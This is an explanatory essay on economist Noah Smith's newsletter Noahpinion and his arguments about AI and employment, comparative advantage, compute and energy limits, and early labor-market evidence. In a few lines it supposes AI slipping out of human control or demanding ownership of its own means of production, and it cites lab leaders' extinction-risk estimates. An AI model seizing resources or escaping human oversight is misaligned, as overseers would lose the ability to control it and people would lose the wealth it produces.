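# Noahpinion: Noah Smith's newsletter and its arguments about AI

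## What is Noahpinion, and where does its optimism about AI come from?

Noahpinion is the American economist Noah Smith's Substack newsletter. It is mostly about economics but regularly covers technology, geopolitics and Japan. The podcaster Liron Shapira, in *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*, put its subscriber count at 441,000 in early 2026. People who debate AI mostly know Smith for arguing that humans could keep well-paid jobs even if machines outdid them at everything, and for making fun of the idea that AI would destroy humanity in a 2023 post. He still holds the first view but has become much more worried about catastrophe. In *AI biosecurity* (2026), a conversation with the technology writer Ramez Naam, he calls defense against AI-designed pathogens the most pressing issue facing humanity.

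Smith describes his career in *So, what is Noahpinion anyway?*. He grew up in Texas, studied physics, lived in Japan for three years, earned a PhD in economics at the University of Michigan and then taught finance as an assistant professor at Stony Brook University in New York. He blogged as a hobby, at first on Google's free Blogspot service. He became a columnist for Bloomberg and left in late 2021 to blog full time. He now writes about five posts a week, roughly three of them free and two for paying subscribers.

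### Robots and jobs, 2013 to 2022

Smith's optimism about automation came late. In January 2013, while he was still teaching, The Atlantic ran his gloomy article about the end of labor. Nextgov's *The end of labor* (2013) reprints the opening. For most of modern history, Smith wrote, about two-thirds of the income of rich countries had gone to people who worked and one-third to people who owned capital. Since 2000 the workers' share had slipped to around 60% or lower. One possible cause was China, whose entry into world trade had roughly doubled the labor force open to multinational companies, but he expected that effect to fade. He called the other possible cause, automation, more sinister. Earlier machines had made workers more productive, which is why the Luddites turned out to be wrong, but computers were now starting to do cognitive work. Smith wrote that "you would be as obsolete as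 a horse" if a five-dollar robot could do everything better than you.

In *New Atlantic column*, Smith (2013) listed some remedies: make it easier to own a small business, push large firms to list on the stock market and, in the extreme case, have the government buy every citizen a diversified portfolio of shares at 18. He told one commenter that the share portfolios would make the economy much less efficient and that he meant them as a last resort. Another commenter raised comparative advantage, the principle that a task is best left to whoever gives up least by doing it, even if someone else does it better. The commenter wrote that people might still have work even if robots were better than them at everything, an argument Smith himself was making nine years later.

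There was pushback from the left too. Parramore (2013), in *Obsolete Humans?*, answered the article with the help of the economist William Lazonick, who blames corporate executives for the lost jobs and lets the robots off. And by August 2014 Smith was edging away from his own headline. The MIT economist David Autor had cited the article as though it were a forecast. Smith (2014), in *A slight clarification about the "end of labor"*, replied that he thought of it as one possibility among many, worth preparing for even if the probability was low. (The Atlantic had picked the title.)

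Smith then became less worried in his Bloomberg columns. Smith (2016), in *Don't Assume Robots Will Be Our Future Co-Workers*, still opened with the horse comparison, alongside a milder scenario in which the rewards go to educated and technically skilled people. Smith (2018), in *Robots Won't Take All Jobs Because Humans Demand New Things*, was more hopeful. In the model he described, automation expands an industry up to a point and only then starts displacing its workers, so an economy that keeps inventing new products keeps needing people. Smith (2019), in *Robots Might Turn Out to Be Great Co-Workers*, advised waiting to see what happens, with a basic income as a fallback if robots displaced many people.

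In *American workers need lots and lots of robots*, published in September 2022, Smith stopped hedging and called the obsolescence of human workers possible in theory but "pure science fiction" in practice. He pointed out that employment among Americans of prime working age was about as high as at its 1990, 2007 and 2019 peaks, and that wages at the bottom had grown faster than wages at the top for a decade. If machines were replacing workers en masse, productivity should have boomed, but it had not. South Korea, Japan and Germany used far more industrial robots than the United States but employed a larger share of their people in manufacturing.

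In 2017, the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo reported that industrial robots cut jobs and wages. Smith countered with six later studies covering Canada, Spain, Japan, Finland and other places, most of which found that robots or similar technology were associated with more hiring. He also dismissed as "hogwash" forecasts that 47% of jobs would vanish, because they rest on asking engineers which tasks they could automate, and a worker who loses a task may well keep the job.

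Several of those studies compare individual companies. A firm that buys robots may hire because it is taking customers from a firm that did not, and a study of the first firm would miss the second firm's layoffs. The national employment figures are better evidence for Smith's conclusion, but they reflect the machines of 2022. His 2013 article had already raised an objection to arguing from past machines, which was that they helped people think and lift, while new ones might do the thinking. To answer it, he needed to explain why people would still have work if machines did cognitive work.

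### The essay with roon

He offered one in a joint post with roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI engineer. It was about generative AI, particularly large language models (LLMs), which train on huge quantities of text to produce text, including computer code. The post was out by December 1, 2022, the day after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

In *Generative AI*, Smith and roon observe that no technology has yet caused mass unemployment, and they explain this by looking at tasks. A metalworker in the 1700s spent much of the day bashing metal with hand tools. Two centuries later, a metalworker directed machines that did the bashing. The job survived, but its tasks changed. Smith jokes that dystopia is when robots take half your jobs, and utopia is when they take half your job. In the model he and roon borrow from Acemoglu and Restrepo, a new technology can make workers more productive at their existing tasks,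 move them to other tasks, or create new tasks, and whether workers gain depends on which effect is strongest.

The authors next argue from comparative advantage. A venture capitalist named "Marc", who types extraordinarily fast, still hires a slower secretary because his hours are worth more in other work. AI is scarce too, they argue, because every use of an advanced model ties up expensive chips, so some work will always be left for people. Smith later wrote a whole essay on this point.

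The third piece is a forecast of what work would feel like. In what the authors call the "sandwich" workflow, a person has an idea and writes a prompt, the AI produces a menu of options, and the person picks one and fixes it. Smith imagined typing bullet points, having software turn them into paragraphs in his own style, and then editing the result. Lawyers would draft briefs this way, and designers would draft TV stands. The evidence came from two products of the time, the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, which suggested the next few lines of a program, and the image generator Midjourney, which made striking pictures but often drew fingers wrong. The authors inferred from such errors that AI thinks differently from people and would therefore complement them.

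This inference is the weak step, since engineers can fix flaws such as badly drawn fingers. Smith and roon partly concede this. They note that the technology changes beyond recognition every 12 months or so, and that they cannot rule out a future AI that is better at everything, in which case their argument would rest entirely on comparative advantage. Critics soon challenged their assumptions. *Noah Smith and "roon"* (2022), a blog reply, objected to "planted axioms" in the metalworker passage, meaning premises that Smith and roon might not know they were making. Romero (2022), in *Generative AI*, makes a better objection with the subtitle "My Enhancement, Your Replacement". If a tool lets one illustrator do the work of four, the task-based account is true of the illustrator who stays, but not of the three who may lose their jobs.

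AI agents, systems that carry out a task over many steps with little supervision, came next. In *The Fall of the Nerds*, published in early 2026, Smith described how they had changed software, the first field affected. AI had begun as a "fancy autocomplete" for people who already knew how to code. A tool such as Anthropic's Claude Code gets access to the user's files and keeps trying until the result is good, so a novice can have a working application in hours. Smith quoted the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who went from about 80% manual and autocomplete coding in November to 80% agent coding in December. Smith compared software engineers to master weavers facing the power loom. In *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, which Asia Times also ran, he admitted that he had not foreseen any of this in 2023 and probably should have, because code is just another language.

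Agents have greatly expanded AI's part in the middle of the sandwich. In 2022 AI wrote a few lines of code and a person fixed them, whereas an agent now writes the program. But Smith (2026), in *AI keeps stubbornly refusing to take our jobs*, still bases his argument on tasks, and points out that engineers who write less code spend more time deciding what to ask for, checking the results and fitting them into products. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, describe nearly the same arrangement as a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich". They write that AI compresses the execution in the middle, and that better models alone will not automate the two outer layers. That is a stronger claim than the 2022 essay made, and it shifts the dispute to the more useful question of how many people the remaining human work will employ.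 People can keep working at both ends of the process in far smaller numbers than the middle once employed, unless demand for the product grows enough to make up for it.

### What he means by techno-optimism

Smith calls Noahpinion "explicitly a techno-optimist blog". He defines techno-optimism as the belief that innovation will be more important and transformative than most people realize, and "usually, though not always, better for the human race". His examples are Covid vaccines and green energy. He describes himself as a standard center-left liberal who wants everyone to have food, housing, health care and a decent wage. He thinks America's biggest economic problem is that it builds too little.

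The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (very likely the model for the fast typist) took the same label much further in "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023. Andreessen holds that more technology can solve any material problem. He likens slowing AI to killing the people it would have saved, and he counts talk of existential risk among the enemy's ideas. Smith's "not always" lets him treat a danger as a fact about a particular technology, while Andreessen tends to treat concern about it as a lack of courage. Smith (2026), in *Roundup #91*, describes cures for rare diseases arriving as measles returns, and self-driving cars passing people dying of fentanyl in the street.

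Smith gives his fullest explanation of why AI should be good news in an interview with two economists, Benzell and Fradkin (2026), *Noah Smith on Blogging, AI Economics, and Elite Overproduction*. He thinks humanity's progress was stalling before AI because new ideas were getting harder to find, birth rates were collapsing and social media was spoiling public debate. He sees AI as a gamble on escaping these problems, comparable to the steam engine, and grants that it could end in catastrophe. He doubts that it will push annual growth above 20%, because land, energy and regulation will hold back everything physical. He said he was "pretty uncertain" about employment, which may surprise readers who know him from his headlines. He is confident that a society that keeps control of what AI produces will find some way to share it, but he said he would lose that confidence if AI slipped out of human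 control.

So Smith's optimism depends on redistribution as well as jobs, and in that respect it is still fairly close to the 2013 idea of share portfolios. He is also still rude about fellow economists. In the same interview, he calls *Power and Progress*, which Acemoglu co-wrote, "fractally bad", although much of Smith's own argument relies on Acemoglu's task model.

### An optimist on the industry's sales pitch

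Smith (2026) criticized the AI companies in a March post, *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*. It opens with a door-to-door salesman selling the Cursed Microwave, which cooks perfectly but paralyzes your family so that none of you can work again, and has a 2 to 25% chance of destroying the human race. Smith thinks this only modestly exaggerates what OpenAI and Anthropic tell the public.

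Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, once put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 2%. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has repeatedly said 25%, but his figure covers things going "really, really badly" as well as extinction, so the two are not directly comparable. People in the field call such a number a p(doom), a personal estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. For some, doom also includes the collapse of civilization with survivors.

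Smith considers why people would build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human at nearly everything. One possible motive is the hope of immortality, since Amodei has written that AI might help to double the human lifespan, but Smith gives more weight to rivalry. Everyone at the two labs believes that if they do not build superintelligence, Elon Musk or the Chinese Communist Party will. Many in San Francisco expect it to arrive through an "intelligence explosion", in which an AI improves itself faster and faster. In *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) has since questioned whether safety debates should center on that event.

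He therefore finds the warnings about extinction less foolish than the rest of the pitch. He believes the lab leaders' fears are sincere, and he compares those who ask for regulation with the scientists who warned about recombinant DNA and nuclear weapons. He would change only the example, and have the labs talk about terrorists using AI to make a virus. He argues that people do not act on dangers they have never seen, and that nobody treated fertilizer as a terrorist threat until Timothy McVeigh blew up a building with it.

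Smith calls the other half of the pitch, that AI will make people economically useless, "a huge own goal". This is sound marketing advice, but as criticism it depends on the labs being wrong about jobs, because a company that expected mass obsolescence and kept quiet would be doing something worse than selling badly. Smith does think the labs are wrong, though he made nearly the same pitch himself 13 years earlier.

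### Who listens to him

The subscriber count is the firmest measure of Smith's reach, but his contacts also indicate it. Patrick Collison, head of the payments firm Stripe, subscribes and has sat for an interview. The economist Paul Krugman has posted a recorded conversation with Smith. Smith told Shapira that he had discussed AI risk with Chad Jones, a growth economist who has written about the dangers of AI. According to YesPress' *Noah Smith*, an undated promotional profile, Smith also co-hosts the podcast *Econ 102* with the technology investor Erik Torenberg and appeared at the 2026 American Dynamism Summit in Washington, which Andreessen's firm runs.

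The evidence that Smith influences policymakers is mostly his own word. He told Shapira that he talks to people in Washington, and that they always ask first whether he is "with the Yudkowsky people", meaning Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of the view that superintelligence would kill everyone. Shapira objected that some people in Washington do support that camp, a few of them privately. Smith's story shows that he has access and suggests that his contacts are tired of warnings like Yudkowsky's, but it does not show that anyone changed a policy because of him.

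In *Roundup #90*, Smith (2026) announced on October 27 that he was joining Coral Capital, a Japanese venture capital firm, as a Venture Partner. He called it a "side gig" that involves a few blog posts and some introductions in the United States. Coral had helped to promote his book on the Japanese economy, and its announcement named robotics, defense and "physical AI" among the defining investment themes of the next decade. He held his views on automation years before he took the job, so it cannot explain them. The job is more relevant to what he writes from now on about robots, defense technology and investment in Japan, where Coral stands to gain if readers agree with him.

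## Could people keep well-paid jobs if AI did everything better?

The 2022 essay with roon used comparative advantage as a fallback argument in case AI ever became better than people at everything. *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (Smith, 2024) starts from the premise that AI may someday beat humans at every conceivable task. Smith still thinks it possible, "perhaps even likely", that the vast majority of people will have good-paying jobs, many of them much like the jobs of 2024.

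Smith wrote the essay with his friends in the AI business in mind. Most of them expect machines to take over one task after another while workers crowd into the tasks that are left, which drives down wages. Smith replies that the opposite has happened so far. The median American earned about 50% more in 2022 than in 1974, after inflation, perhaps because people invented new tasks, such as dance therapy, faster than machines took over old ones. But an AI that could do everything could do the new tasks too, so he needs another argument.

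### Why the better worker doesn't do everything

Absolute advantage, which Smith also calls competitive advantage, means being able to do a task better than someone else. Comparative advantage means being able to do it at a lower opportunity cost, which is the value of the best alternative you give up. Someone who is worse than everyone at everything, but slightly less bad at drawing portraits, has a comparative advantage in portraits.

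Smith returns to Marc and his slower secretary, an example he got from Greg Mankiw's economics textbook. (Mankiw got it from Paul Samuelson.) The secretary has a job because Marc's time is limited, and if there were two of Marc, the second might do the typing instead.

Smith calls this kind of limit, which holds back one kind of worker or machine but not others, a producer-specific constraint. *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* names compute, the computing power needed to run AI, as the constraint specific to AI. The world has a finite amount of compute at any moment, and human brains and muscles use none. Energy isn't specific to AI, because people need it too.

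He then gives a numerical example, using a gigaflop as a token unit of compute. One gigaflop produces $1,000 of value in an hour-long doctor's appointment, while a human doctor produces $200. But the same gigaflop could produce $2,000 doing electrical engineering, so using it for the appointment means a net loss of $1,000. The human doctor gives up much less, because nothing else she could do with the hour is worth much.

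Smith doesn't say what her next-best option is, so suppose she could produce $50 of engineering. If the AI does the engineering and she sees the patient, together they produce $2,200. If they swap jobs, they produce $1,050. For each dollar of doctoring, the AI's owner gives up two dollars of engineering, while she gives up 25 cents, so she should be the doctor even though the AI is five times better at it.

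Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* gives a more familiar example. Algorithms have surpassed radiologists at reading chest X-rays, but radiologists still talk to patients, coordinate with other clinicians and judge whether an abnormality needs treatment. That division of labor is easier to believe in because people keep the tasks machines can't yet do well. Smith's claim is bolder, since his doctor still sees the patient even though AI could do every part of the appointment better.

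### What the doctor would earn

The example shows who should see the patient but not how much that person would earn, and Smith promises high pay in his title. A simple calculation, which is not Smith's, illustrates what that pay depends on.

She does a fifth as much doctoring in an hour as the gigaflop does, so an employer who can rent the gigaflop will pay her at most a fifth of its price. If the gigaflop costs $2,000 because engineering firms will pay that much for it, the employer will pay her at most $400. If it costs $10, the most she will get is $2. She is just as good a doctor in both cases, and doctoring is still her comparative advantage.

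Her pay has a second limit, since no employer will pay her more than the $200 her hour produces. Writing $p$ for the price of the gigaflop and $w$ for her hourly wage:

$$w \le \min\left(\$200,\ \frac{p}{5}\right)$$

So expensive compute doesn't make her rich, but her pay starts to fall once the price of compute drops below $1,000. A $2 wage might still buy a lot if AI had made everything else as cheap as doctoring, but it would buy much less if food, housing and electricity stayed expensive.

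Other writers have made the general point without the arithmetic. *On comparative advantage and AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds "no iron law of economics" that there will be as many jobs as people who want them, or that the jobs will pay above some threshold. *Why I'm worried about job loss*, a reply to the writer David Oks rather than to Smith, describes people keeping a comparative advantage in a few leftover tasks at a fraction of today's wages. Econlib reports a 2025 result by Restrepo, Acemoglu's co-author on the robot study, that wages converge to the cost of the compute needed to replicate a worker's skills, which applies the doctor's ceiling to everyone.

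### Does it matter how cheap compute gets?

A commenter named Johannes Hoefler raised this objection almost at once, asking what would be left of the argument if AI became exponentially cheaper, as microchips and solar panels had. Smith added an update saying that no amount of abundance could make comparative advantage irrelevant, so critics couldn't beat the argument by naming "bigger and bigger numbers". He argued that more AI means more production, and that a richer society has to spend its money on something. That spending, he said, raises the price of AI's most productive uses, which raises the opportunity cost of using AI for anything else.

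He also expects the new wealth to raise human pay. If AI made the economy grow by 10% or 20% a year and income reached $10 million per person, he writes, rich people would readily pay $300 for a haircut or $2,000 for a doctor's appointment.

Smith is right that low running costs don't eliminate opportunity cost. If a gigaflop can earn $2,000 in engineering, using it for something else costs $2,000, even if the electricity is free. But the price of compute depends on what one more gigaflop would earn, which is usually less than the first ones earn, because firms start with the most valuable engineering projects. Once an extra gigaflop earns less in engineering than the $1,000 it could earn in doctoring, AI starts to work as a doctor. Demand for compute would have to keep pace with supply indefinitely to prevent this, and Smith asserts that it will without showing it.

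The reply is weakest if people can expand compute cheaply. Suppose anyone can add another gigaflop for $10. A clinic can then buy its own instead of taking one from the engineers. As long as the rental price stays above $10, somebody can profit by building more, so competition pushes the price toward $10. Extra demand leads to more data centers instead of raising the price, and the ceiling on the doctor's wage falls to $2. How fast we build new compute matters more to her wage than anything else in the example, though Smith writes that it doesn't matter.

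The $2,000 appointment has a similar problem, because even a patient rich enough to afford it would have little reason to pay that much to a worse doctor when the AI charges $10. The patient might want a human in the room, and that preference could preserve plenty of jobs, but this is a different argument from comparative advantage.

The blogger Kevin Drum made the complaint more bluntly, in a passage the economics blog Angry Bear quotes in *Will AI take all the jobs?* (2024). Drum doubted that everyone would keep working just because "that last 0.01% of compute power" had a better use. He thought the other use would have to be far more valuable, and that an extra 1% of GDP wouldn't be enough. In strict theory, even a tiny gain makes the trade worthwhile, but the workers who make it possible could then receive only a share of that tiny gain.

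### Horses, energy and Smith's other worries

Smith himself raises the most serious difficulty, which is that comparative advantage makes well-paid jobs possible but doesn't guarantee them. He takes the example of horses from a list of the limits of comparative advantage that the economist Tyler Cowen published in 2013. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but their owners still sent them to slaughter. Horses needed urban land for their stables and people's time for their care, and after motor vehicles arrived, people had more profitable uses for both. Food wasn't the reason, since calories were getting cheaper.

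Smith thinks the equivalent resource for humans is energy. AI might become so valuable that its owners bid up the price of energy until ordinary people couldn't afford fuel, electricity, manufactured goods or even food. If more energy were all it took to make more compute, he writes, "it could make economic sense to starve human beings". He gives two milder precedents. Agribusiness uses most of the Colorado River's water and sometimes leaves nearby households short. Growing cash crops in India in the late 1800s probably worsened a famine that killed millions.

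He has two reasons for thinking it won't come to that. First, most governments would restrict AI's energy use or tax its owners before they let their citizens starve. Second, turning energy into compute is hard. He cites Rock's Law, which holds that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Energy prices haven't changed much over the long run, so he concludes that chip-specific bottlenecks must be driving up the cost. If so, comparative advantage could support a high standard of living without any government help.

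Rock's Law is poor evidence for this because it describes the price of a factory, not the price of what the factory makes. A new fab can cost twice as much as the last one and still produce cheaper computing because its chips do so much more, which is roughly what has happened for decades.

Smith has other worries even if the jobs survive. Most people might get a 10% raise while Sam Altman, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and a few others become "quadrillionaires". Comparative advantage could also shift faster than people can retrain. He imagines AI replacing doctors for ten years, until AI's rising opportunity cost makes human doctors worth using again, but by then the medical schools have shriveled.

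Finally, the essay assumes that humans own the AI and collect the profits, but AI might successfully demand ownership of its own means of production. Smith gives this possibility only a few lines, although his answer to the energy problem depends on human ownership, since a government can't easily tax or ration a system it doesn't control.

### Newman, Mowshowitz and the case for building only fabs

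A week after the essay came out, the software entrepreneur Steve Newman pressed Smith on energy. In emails he later published in *Conversation with Noah Smith*, Newman imagines a planetary overlord who cares only about material wealth, and asks why it would feed and house inefficient human workers. The robot that farms could instead clear land for a chip factory, the farmland could hold solar panels, and the materials used to maintain houses could go into more robots. Newman accepts that compute is limited at any given moment, but argues that employing people also has an opportunity cost, because the resources that keep them alive could be used to build more chip factories.

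Smith compared this to a classic example from introductory economics, in which one person is born owning everything and everyone else starves. That outcome is Pareto optimal, meaning nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. Smith thereby concedes that a market can use every resource efficiently and still leave people with nothing to live on if they own nothing and their labor is worth too little.

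Smith wrote that he didn't know whether an economy would devote its resources to turning energy into compute, and that it "depends on technological considerations". Newman also questioned Rock's Law. He said individual fabs might become more expensive, but the world would presumably keep building them, and if the next generation cost too much, it would build more of the previous one. Smith agreed.

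Smith and Newman ended up agreeing on most of it. There should be plenty of human work if some limit stops people from devoting ever more resources to AI, whether that limit is natural or artificial, such as a cap on the energy that goes to data centers. Or a government could distribute the wealth, in which case people might not have conventional jobs but wouldn't need them. If none of this happened, a large part of the population could end up destitute, though both men thought this should be quite avoidable. Smith added that the danger arises only if AI replaces human skills of every kind. Newman doesn't expect any serious natural limit, so he thinks the outcome depends on policy.

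Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes long weekly surveys of AI news, focuses on how much people would earn. Replying to another writer's version of the comparative advantage argument, he accepted that human labor would keep some value but argued that it might pay less than a person needs to live on. The doctor who can earn $2 an hour can't support herself if staying alive costs her $5. Smith's essay allows for this in its passage on energy, where he again answers that either chips will stay hard to make or governments will step in. Smith and these critics agree about comparative advantage but disagree about how long compute will stay scarce, and Smith is more confident that governments will deal with the consequences.

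### What a formal model finds about wages

In a second update, Smith sent readers to a model of the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning here AI that can do all the work people do. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, divide work into tasks of differing complexity. Machines can do every task up to a certain level of complexity, which rises over time at a rate the model takes as given. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), Korinek's overview of the same work, describes a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. Automation tends to lower wages by taking tasks away from people, while more capital tends to raise them by making the tasks that only people can do more valuable.

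The results depend heavily on an assumption about the hardest tasks. If complexity has an upper limit, machines reach it in finite time and wages collapse, however much people save. If it has no limit, and enough work lies far out at the difficult end, there is always something left for people and wages can keep rising. But if there are too few of these very hard tasks, wages eventually collapse anyway. (A footnote expresses the hope that some of the tasks involved in writing economics papers are very hard indeed.)

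The effect on wages also depends on how fast automation happens. In the aggressive scenario, output grows about ten times as fast as under business as usual, and workers very quickly become interchangeable with compute. In another scenario, a burst of automation sharply lowers wages at first, but capital then accumulates until labor is scarce again and wages recover.

Smith sees the bad case as a large but partial collapse. People lose the premium they now charge for their skills, but "we'll never become obsolete". He is right that pay wouldn't fall to zero, because a worker who is interchangeable with a machine earns what the machine would earn for the same work. But that amount is the ceiling from the doctor example, and nothing in the model guarantees that a person can live on it.

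Smith is too reassuring about the timing. He says the change comes abruptly when machines take over the last task, but in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, wages grow at first and then "collapse before full automation is achieved". By then, too many workers are competing for too few human tasks, and the surplus workers have to compete with machines. Smith also told Newman that people will stay valuable as long as there are some skills only humans have, but by the same reasoning, a few such skills aren't enough to hold up everyone's pay.

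Smith also mentions that scarce land or energy could put "long-term downward pressure" on wages. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* describes a worse possible outcome, in which fixed resources such as minerals hold back growth until the economy stagnates and wages collapse. Wages rise for a while even in some of the bad scenarios, so we can't tell from healthy wages today which scenario we're in.

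### The 2026 repost and the case for limiting data centers

In 2026 Smith reposted *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* with a new preface. He says he claimed only that good jobs are possible, and that one thing that could preserve them is a constraint on AI that doesn't apply to humans. He writes that most people thought he was saying comparative advantage guarantees good jobs no matter how good AI gets.

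This is mostly fair, though readers who came away with the simple version had some excuse. The original post included both the horses and the warning that possible doesn't mean guaranteed. But it also included the phrase "perhaps even likely", and the word "possible" isn't in the title. The post was for paying subscribers, and its free portion ended with Marc's secretary, before any of the caveats.

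In the preface, Smith also now says that the real economic danger is that AI will "gobble up all the land and energy", not that it will take all our jobs. He invites people to read the essay as a case for some limit on data centers, though perhaps not the hard cap that Senator Bernie Sanders wants. In 2024 he had called it an open question whether governments would need to do anything.

Smith had already proposed this in 2024. Within days of publishing the essay, he told Newman that a limit on the energy going to data centers was the "one simple super-regulation" that would keep AI from crowding people out. *How I would regulate AI*, from the same year, gives the idea its own heading, "Reserve resources for human use", and offers one simple regulation as a way to keep humans from becoming economically obsolete like horses.

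A limit of this kind would greatly reduce the horse problem. If data centers can't outbid households for electricity, or farmers for land, then AI can't price people out of food and heating. It is less clear that the limit would protect wages. Smith treats limits on compute and limits on energy as the same thing in the end, since both restrict data centers, but a cap on energy doesn't cap how much computing engineers can get from each unit of it. If chips and software keep improving, the same electricity will run more AI every year. The price of the doctor's gigaflop could then still drop to $10, and her wage to $2 an hour, even if the limit made her power bill easier to pay.

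Korinek and Suh calculate that slowing automation can bring workers significant gains, but that society gives up a growing share of its output. A country that imposed a strict cap would face increasing pressure to lift it.

Smith also suggested a policy to Newman that doesn't depend on wages. A government could nationalize natural resources and pay the proceeds to ordinary people through a fund like Alaska's, which sends residents a yearly dividend from oil money. He thought this would be easier than collectivizing AI itself and would have the same result in the long run. The idea resembles the share portfolios he proposed in 2013. The doctor might not have a job, but she could live well on her dividend whatever happened to the price of compute.

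## What does he think AI is doing to the economy now?

The argument from comparative advantage is about a future economy. Smith is more cautious about the present one, and thinks most people who claim to know what AI is doing to it are guessing.

### Young graduates and the "canaries"

In *Stop pretending you know what AI does to the economy*, Smith (2025) argued that AI had done no detectable harm to the American job market, which was about as strong as it had ever been. The journalist Derek Thompson had suggested in 2025 that recent college graduates might be struggling to find work because of AI. Smith compared this idea, which other news articles soon treated as fact, to a song stuck in people's heads.

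Smith drew some of his evidence from Martha Gimbel, who runs the Budget Lab, a research center at Yale. Graduates had lost part of their usual advantage over non-graduates in finding work, but she pointed out that most of the change came before generative AI, according to Marginal Revolution's *Noah Smith on the economics of AI* (2025). Smith concluded that the evidence was "very strongly against" AI killing jobs for new graduates or for anyone else. In *The Evidence That AI Is Destroying Jobs For Young People Just Got Stronger*, Thompson quotes that conclusion and says he too had considered the debate settled until he got an email from Stanford about a new paper.

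In *AI and jobs, again*, Smith compared the Stanford paper with one that had come out just before it. Sarah Eckhardt and Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, had compared unemployment in jobs more and less exposed to AI, where exposure means how many of a job's tasks AI could do or help with. They found no detectable difference using three of their five measures of exposure, and a difference of 0.2 or 0.3 percentage points using the other two.

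In "Canaries in the Coal Mine?", the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen also separated workers by age, using records from the payroll company ADP. Between late 2022 and July 2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, fell by 6%, while employment of older workers in those occupations rose by 6 to 9%.

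Smith couldn't see why AI would hurt only the young. A software company that needs fewer engineers might stop hiring 22-year-olds, but it wouldn't also rush to hire 40-year-olds, and companies seemed to be doing both. Some group will do worse than the rest over any three years, so he suspected people were finding a struggling group first and blaming AI afterwards. He also thought it fishy that wage growth hadn't slowed even for the most exposed workers, since weaker demand for labor should reduce pay as well as headcount.

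In a later update, he relayed a possible answer from the economist Joshua Gans, which is that AI may substitute for what people learn in school but complement what they learn on the job. That would give a company good reason to hire the 40-year-old.

*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) compares young workers in occupations exposed to AI with people of the same age in less exposed ones. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment fell about 11% in the first group and grew about 10% in the second. Employment in the first group is therefore about 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the second, up from 15% in July 2025. Roughly half of the 19% gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations.

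This weakens Smith's suspicion that the economists had picked a group that was merely unlucky. If these workers had done badly in 2025 by chance, we would expect them to start catching up with everyone else, but they fell further behind after the economists identified them. The update also supports Gans's explanation, because young people lost ground in occupations that depend on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, while experienced workers gained in occupations that depend on practice.

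The cause is uncertain. Fortune (2026) lists other explanations, such as high interest rates and overhiring by technology firms. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the gap remains when they adjust for interest rates or exclude technology firms, but shrinks when they account for education. Some of the divergence began before generative AI was widely used, and the gap is larger in their ADP sample than in national surveys. Iscenko and Millet (2026) call the diagnosis flawed, and Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* calls claims of harm to particular groups premature.

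Smith's objection about wages has held up better. The change still appears mainly in employment rather than base pay. However, base pay excludes bonuses and shares, and employers often stop hiring before they change salaries.

Other figures suggest that beginners are having the hardest time. Unemployment among new graduates reached 5.6% in early 2026, according to SIEPR, a Stanford policy institute that says AI may be part of the reason. Software job postings have recovered, but Indeed Hiring Lab found that senior roles made up 71% of the net increase between May 2025 and May 2026.

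Smith is still right about the economy as a whole, where the Stanford team also sees no widespread displacement, but his "anyone, really" in 2025 went too far. He was more careful in February 2026, when he wrote in the subtitle of *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story* that AI might take your job but probably won't crash the economy.

### Productivity, growth and science

Smith is just as unsure about productivity, the amount people produce per hour of work. In early 2026 Brynjolfsson argued that AI had caused a productivity boom. He cited revised figures that cut about 403,000 jobs from the previous year's payroll growth while output stayed strong. He put productivity growth for 2025 at about 2.7%, nearly double the past decade's 1.4% average. Gimbel doubted that AI was responsible. Smith asked in *Roundup #78* whether AI had caused a boom and answered, "We don't know."

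Acemoglu expects little from AI. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he estimates that AI could affect about 20% of work, weighted by pay, and that companies will find it profitable to automate about 23% of that within ten years. This comes to 4.6% of all work. He puts the average saving on those tasks at about 14.4% of their cost, and multiplies:

$$0.046 \times 0.144 \approx 0.0066$$

Acemoglu therefore estimates that AI would raise total factor productivity by a total of about 0.66% over a decade. Total factor productivity is how much an economy produces with a given amount of labor and equipment.

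Smith treats Acemoglu as the leading AI pessimist, someone who expects AI to destroy jobs and increase inequality without doing much for productivity. This can happen when AI is only slightly cheaper than the workers it replaces. If software costing $48,000 a year replaces a worker who earns $50,000, the worker loses the full salary, but the economy gains only $2,000.

Acemoglu's inputs are easier to dispute. His 23% figure comes from computer vision research and his savings estimate comes from experiments with early LLM tools, so neither reflects today's AI agents. If AI caused even half of the extra 1.3 points of productivity growth in Brynjolfsson's estimate for 2025, it would have raised productivity about as much in one year as Acemoglu expected in ten. But output per hour also rises when companies buy more equipment, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable.

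Smith also rejects Acemoglu's remedy, which is for society to steer AI toward tools that complement workers. In *AI's big messaging pivot*, Smith (2026) says nobody can "mandate the economic value of a technology before it exists," but adds that AI researchers might choose to work on applications that give people "superpowers" rather than copy what people already do. That is close to what Acemoglu wants, except that researchers would do the steering instead of society.

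Forecasts of growth differ even more widely. In *Roundup #88*, Smith (2026) describes a public bet with a $425,000 pot between people who expect explosive growth, mostly AI researchers, and skeptics, mostly economists. The optimists are betting on growth of 15%. Smith calls their position even more extreme than AI experts' optimistic forecast of 5.3% in a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. He doubts that growth will exceed 20%, which is consistent with either side winning.

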